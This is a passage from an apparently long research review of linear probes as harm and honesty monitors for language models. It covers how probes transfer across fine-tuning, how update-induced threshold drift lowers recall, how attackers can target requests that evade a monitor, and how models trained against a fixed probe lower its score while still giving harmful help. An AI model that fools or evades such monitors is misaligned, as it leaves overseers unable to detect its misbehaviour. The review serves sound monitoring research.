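| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
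| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated both the sex information and the parity gap, but it made error rates far more unequal. It also distorted the model's probabilities, making the average predicted chance of a high-level job 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. Among people with the same outcome, sex was slightly easier to read than before. Linear erasure had a similar flaw in the surgeon and nurse example, where removing gender overall left it readable within each profession.

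Class-conditional invariance avoided most of these drawbacks. On the Dutch data, its advantage over ordinary training is less certain, because the paper's seed-by-seed results show an equalized-odds gap of 0.06 to 0.07 instead of 0.03.

Marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap, the difference in error rates between groups, on four of the five datasets of personal records, but narrowed it on the fifth and in both X-ray tasks. For edema, a milder setting produced a smaller equalized-odds gap (0.02) than full strength did, with a parity gap of 0.07.

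The difference probably comes from how much sex information the task requires. Men in the Dutch data are far more likely to have the outcome, so even a hidden state that recorded *only* the true outcome would partly reveal sex. A probe reading it would have an AUROC of

(1 + 0.62 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.71

This is close to the 0.77 that the probes reached after ordinary training. Removing the sex information therefore meant removing much of what the model needed to predict occupation. Edema appears in 31% of the men's test images and 21% of the women's, and the same calculation for it gives 0.55. The probes reached 0.98, so most of the sex information was unnecessary for the task, and the model could lose it with little harm to its performance.

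So a concept can be readable just because it correlates with the answer. If a model refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones, a probe could predict harmfulness very accurately from a hidden state that recorded only the decision to refuse.

#### Probes that disagreed

Some attempts to hide patients' sex in the X-rays failed, and Parikh and colleagues detected this only because they used several kinds of probe. In a separate set of 51 configurations for edema, each trained once, they tried a version of LEACE that also covers some nonlinear functions of the hidden state. Linear probes then performed near chance, but the best nonlinear probes still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91. Obliviator reduced every probe's AUROC to about 0.5, but also lowered the AUROC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75.

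### Readability as a predictor of unequal outcomes

Researchers disagree about whether readable attributes lead to unequal outcomes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images all encode attributes such as age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair they are. Unlike a successful probe alone, this method also measures outcomes.

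Readability can be an unreliable guide to fairness gaps. In the Dutch results, the model with the lowest sex probe score had the largest equalized-odds gap. Gaps can also be small when readability is high. Parikh and colleagues trained X-ray models against an adversary like the one Elazar and Goldberg used. Sex was still readable with an AUROC of 0.95, but the equalized-odds gap for edema averaged only 0.03 and the parity gap 0.07. The models still detected edema well, with an AUROC of 0.84, which matters because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap on either criterion.

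Another of their measurements comes closer to showing whether the model uses sex. They trained probes to read sex from the model's final edema score and from its hidden states, among patients with the same true outcome. After ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.98 for the hidden states and 0.61 for the score, so most of what made sex readable inside the model had no visible effect on the diagnosis. The comparison could still miss some uses of sex, since a model can use an attribute to make its scores similar for both groups, as the networks trained for parity apparently did.

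Kim and colleagues also compared readability and dependence with differences in accuracy between groups. For each finding, they subtracted the lowest AUROC among four racial groups from the highest. The average difference was 0.071, and removing race from the hidden states reduced it only to 0.070. Removing heart failure and a related heart condition raised it to 0.079.

Kim and colleagues' study included CheXzero, which *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had used as a leading example of demographic bias. That paper compared the model with three radiologists and reported that it encoded demographic information beyond human levels. Kim and colleagues found that removing race linearly lowered CheXzero's diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0013, but its accuracy still differed by 0.059 between racial groups.

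These differences partly reflect noise. Choosing the best and worst groups separately for each finding produces some difference by chance, especially when a group is small. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUROCs were between 0.752 and 0.767. The results are good evidence that removing race linearly doesn't make the models equally accurate for all groups, but they do not show that the models are systematically much less accurate for one group.

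### Why no hidden state is fair for every task

The guarantees that Parikh and colleagues describe apply to one population and one task. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that no useful one-time transformation of personal data can ensure that every classifier that later uses the data will be fair.

If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, someone in one group must get a yes and someone in the other a no. In a population where half the people are like the first person and half are like the second, one group always gets a yes and the other always gets a no, so the demographic parity gap is 1. Any transformed data that allows a classifier to give different answers therefore allows an unfair one for some population. In practice, the population a classifier is used on can differ from the designer's data. A designer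 might have data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second.

Equalized odds is impossible even for a fixed population if the same transformed data must work for two tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. The data must allow perfect predictions for both tasks, and every classifier built on it must satisfy equalized odds for both. The perfect loan classifier must therefore satisfy equalized odds even when someone uses it to predict who will finish a degree, and vice versa.

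To see the problem, divide each group into four parts according to whether people repay and whether they finish. Fairness of the loan classifier on the degree task means that the proportion of repayers among those who finish is the same in both groups, and likewise among those who don't. Fairness of the degree classifier on the loan task does the same for the proportion who finish among repayers and among non-repayers. Together these proportions determine the relative sizes of all four parts. Both groups must therefore have the same repayment rate and the same completion rate. If either rate differs, no transformation can meet all the requirements. (The argument assumes that the two tasks are neither identical nor exact opposites.)

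The theorem allows arbitrary changes to the population, but some changes are harmless. Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds when the outcome becomes more common in one group, as long as people with a given outcome still look the same, whereas marginal invariance does not. When they increased the difference between the groups in how common the outcome was, the parity gap under marginal invariance rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

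### From fairness to harm monitors

The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a reliable monitor, because a monitor only has to follow one model's decisions, which is easier than constraining every classifier that someone might build, as a fair transformation must. But the proof for demographic parity works by choosing the population after the classifier is fixed, and an attacker can do the same. If even one type of harmful request evades the monitor and gets the model to comply, an attacker can send only requests of that type, and the monitor's recall on that attacker's traffic will be zero regardless of its recall in testing.

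The X-ray results may make readable concepts look less useful for monitoring than they are. Sex has little to do with most of the findings, so using it would do little to help a diagnostic model. Harmfulness is closely connected to whether a model should refuse, so it is more like heart failure in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Training a model to refuse harmful requests strongly favors using some information about harm, but the model does not have to use the copy that the monitor reads.

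The biggest difference is what researchers can measure outside the model. Patient records give a person's sex and later notes give the diagnosis, so a researcher can calculate error rates for men and women without a probe. Parikh and colleagues used this method to discover that a Dutch model with almost no readable sex information had become less fair on one criterion. A similar check is possible for some harms. For example, if a model writes attack code, an expert can inspect the code or run it in isolation.

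Other harms leave no such record. Researchers have to know how well a model could have done on a test before they can establish that it deliberately underperformed, and they have to know what information it had before they can establish that it lied. Developers often label such cases from the prompt or from instructions they gave the model, then train and test a probe on those labels. A high score means that the probe agrees with the labels, but if both are wrong, developers may have no separate measure of the behaviour with which to find out.

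## Whether a concept stays readable as the model is trained further

Developers usually keep changing a model after fitting a probe to monitor it. They fine-tune it or release a successor, and each change shifts the hidden states the probe reads. They then need to know whether the old probe still works, whether a new one would work, and whether either tracks what the model does.

Further training can change whether a concept is readable without changing the model's behavior, or the reverse. In the three-number network, training could turn h1 into noise without affecting the output. The old probe and any refitted one would then fail, while the model would write attack code exactly as before. Training could also stop the model from writing attack code while leaving h1 perfectly readable.

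### Old probes on new models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harm probes to four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

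Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. He tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated between the base model and each successor.

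| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The old probes worked about as well as before, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in their performance. New probes fitted to the successor models did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.96.

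A rotation of 30 degrees need not weaken a probe much. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, rotating the line between their centres by an angle θ reduces their separation along the old direction to cos θ times its former value. At 30 degrees, 87% of the separation remains, and a probe's AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.87. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes do not read.

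Distillation also rotated 38 other directions by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. These directions were built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, and his labels mark which requests a model should refuse. But chat models, unlike base models, are trained in how to respond to harmful requests, and the same probe was about equally accurate on both. So, as with race in the X-ray networks, a probe's accuracy on the trained model is weak evidence that training made the model use the information the probe detects.

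#### False alarms on prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos also tried the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake. On the base models, the probes distinguished its toxic prompts from benign ones that merely sound harmful with an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the text. Moving the probes to the successors changed their AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053, so they carried over here too, although they performed worse on these prompts to begin with.

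The probes evidently respond in part to whether a prompt sounds harmful. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts.

Thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. A threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the base models.

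### Thresholds after an update

An update to the model can also make a monitor's threshold unsuitable without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so the monitor flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold is now only 1.33 above the average, so the monitor flags 9% of harmless prompts.

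In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 16 public model updates, testing two of them on two datasets each. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the updated model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

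Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version produced the largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. When a probe was moved between two versions of the Mistral chat model, false alarms almost disappeared, but recall fell from 74% to 37%. The drop in recall is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms because missed prompts are harder to notice.

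The repair takes little effort. Shire and Kim stored 1,000 harmless prompts, ran them through the new model and used the resulting scores to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold this way needs no new labels, but a developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure recall.

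*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard probes became clearly less accurate after small amounts of training on refusals. Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused no comparable drop. According to the paper, an updated model may still encode the concept after the old probe has stopped reading it reliably, in which case a new probe would solve the problem.

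*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports failures of both kinds. Probes fitted to a model that was still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Separately, the researchers tried an objective that pulled each hidden state towards a simplified reconstruction of itself. The model predicted text as well as before, but new probes lost accuracy too. The paper concludes that the information was gone. The erasure experiments showed that a failed probe cannot prove this, but a developer who relied on such probes would have lost the monitor whether or not the information remained.

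### Training against a probe

In the studies above, training did not depend on the probe. Training is more likely to make a probe unreliable when the developer trains the model to lower the probe's score. This objective differs from the added losses described earlier, which are meant to make a concept readable.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used this method to make models less harmful and more honest. The loss was

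L = L_probe + β × L_KL

L_probe = average over the reply's tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score for a token, and a positive score indicates harm or dishonesty. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, a token that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. L_KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and the constant β sets its weight. This term discourages training from lowering the score by making the model unable to answer anything.

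Each training step had up to four parts:

1. The model wrote replies to eight harmful prompts and eight harmless ones.
2. The probe scored every token of the replies.
3. The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights in the model to reduce the loss.
4. In the refitted version, they also trained the probe further, on the hidden states that the updated model produced for a fixed set of labelled examples.

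The fixed version skipped the last part. The researchers ran 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. They tried a single linear probe, as well as sets of probes, both linear and nonlinear, that trigger if any probe in the set does.

For harmfulness, they chose two models that comply with most harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse. The other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the directions that produce refusals. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much real help a reply gives with a harmful request.

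When the probes were kept fixed, the probe loss (L_probe) fell to zero, but the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models, so models can learn to lower a monitor's score without changing their behaviour. When the probes were refitted, harmfulness fell substantially, and the researchers could choose versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on three standard benchmarks.

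The less harmful models did not learn to refuse; explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a reply that described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and included a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The loss penalizes only how a reply is represented inside the model, so a recipe or a string of repeated words satisfies it as well as a refusal does.

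Honesty improved more cleanly. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes when asked plainly. The share of honest results rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The trained model's replies stayed coherent. When asked to prove that the *T. rex* never existed, it pointed out that the dinosaur had existed.

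### Readable before and after

Harmfulness and dishonesty both stayed readable after training with refitted probes. When the researchers then fitted new linear probes from scratch, these reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

But they stayed just as readable in the models whose behaviour hardly improved. The table shows the results for training against a single linear probe.

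| Probe during training | Harmful compliance | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | Still high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refitted | Much lower | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A developer who saw only the last two columns could not tell which model gives harmful help. This agrees with Mishra and colleagues' finding that harm signals at the end of a request are largely independent of the decision to refuse.

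How the study tested the new probes helps explain this. The researchers trained the probes on hidden states the model produced while processing replies from an existing dataset, then tested them on more replies from the same source. The AUROC therefore measures how well the model's hidden states separate harmful from harmless text that the model didn't write. A model can keep that ability whatever it does when writing its own replies.

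The dishonesty figure is also less reassuring on other data. New probes tested on MASK, the benchmark on which honesty had improved, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72. Training had lowered it only slightly, from 0.73, but a monitor that weak would miss many lies at any acceptable rate of false alarms.

In one example from the paper, a harmless reply reinterpreted "bomb" as food, and a new probe gave its highest scores to that word. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to an alarming word. The OR-Bench results raise the same doubt.

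#### Testing whether the decision uses the direction

The change in behaviour with refitted probes suggests that the training affected something the model uses, but it does not show that the model now uses the readable direction to choose its reply. The loss scored tokens in replies that the model was already writing. Once a model has started writing a fajita recipe, its hidden states will look like those for a recipe, so a low score may be a result of the harmless reply rather than its cause.

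The researchers' one relevant intervention was to remove the directions associated with refusal from the trained models. Their harmfulness scores changed by only −0.03 to +0.07, whereas the same treatment raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. This shows that the new behaviour does not depend much on those refusal directions, which is unsurprising in models that rarely refuse. It does not show whether the behaviour depends on the direction that a harm probe reads.

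A better test would edit the hidden state at the last token before the reply begins, so that the reply can't influence the probe's reading. It would fit a new probe at that position and copy only the harm component from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one. If the model uses this component, it should start to treat the harmful request as an ordinary one. Copying everything except the harm component would show whether anything else can drive the decision. As with the earlier swaps, the difference between the average harmful and harmless states is a safer direction to use than the probe's weights, and later layers may need the same edit. Running both swaps on the models trained with fixed probes as well would show whether refitting changed what the direction does, since it is equally readable in both sets of models.

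### The dispute over training on internals

The results bear on an argument about whether developers should train on a model's internals. In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". The essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his rule that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produces it or on the tools that examine that method. Developers use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and Mowshowitz argues that training on them teaches the model to defeat them. The essay also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

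The issue came up again when the company Goodfire invested in this kind of training. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes its goal as using interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to guide their training. In February 2026, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered the company's critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. It argues that researchers should find out whether the technique is safe, but does not claim that developers should use it on their most capable models.

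Nanda points out that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Some properties may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce a loss, so if good behaviour is easy to learn, fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning to behave well.

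The objection he takes most seriously is that developers need interpretability as a test set, a check kept out of training so that it stays independent. He replies that it is not yet clear how useful this check is, since he trusts no existing lie detector. One commenter answered that if a developer trains on internals and then sees no bad behaviour there, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides it. The commenter also feared that companies would assume a useful method was harmless until somebody proved otherwise, instead of first showing that it was safe.

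#### What the newer results settle

Training against a probe did not ruin later probes in the experiments on harmfulness and honesty, contrary to what the strongest form of the prohibition implies. An earlier, smaller experiment also suggests that training only on outputs gives later probes no special protection. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each toxic comment and trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. A text classifier judged the replies in one version, and a linear probe judged them in another.

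| Judge of toxicity | Toxic replies | New probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

Toxicity was harder to read after training on outputs alone than after training on a probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy, so the exact ranking may not replicate. In a second experiment, they added the probe's score to an ordinary training loss, and new probes reached at least 0.957 with or without that term.

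Nanda had guessed that developers who trained with a fixed probe could still fit a new one afterwards, and that regularly refitting the probe would work better but pose more danger to later probes. The first guess was right, and refitting did work better, but the danger has not appeared so far. When the researchers discarded the probe after every step and fitted another from scratch, some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer's AUROC fell by at most 0.04. However, Nanda worried that repeated refitting would eventually make a concept unreadable, and 50 steps on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters is a short test of that.

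The argument about a test set is harder to settle with these experiments. In all of them, researchers could tell without a probe whether the training had worked, by checking the outputs for harmful instructions, toxic replies, or answers that contradict what the model says elsewhere. Mowshowitz, however, is concerned with misbehaviour that does not show in the output. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that even for toxicity, they cannot tell whether training removed the toxic reasoning or left it in place and only made the replies polite.
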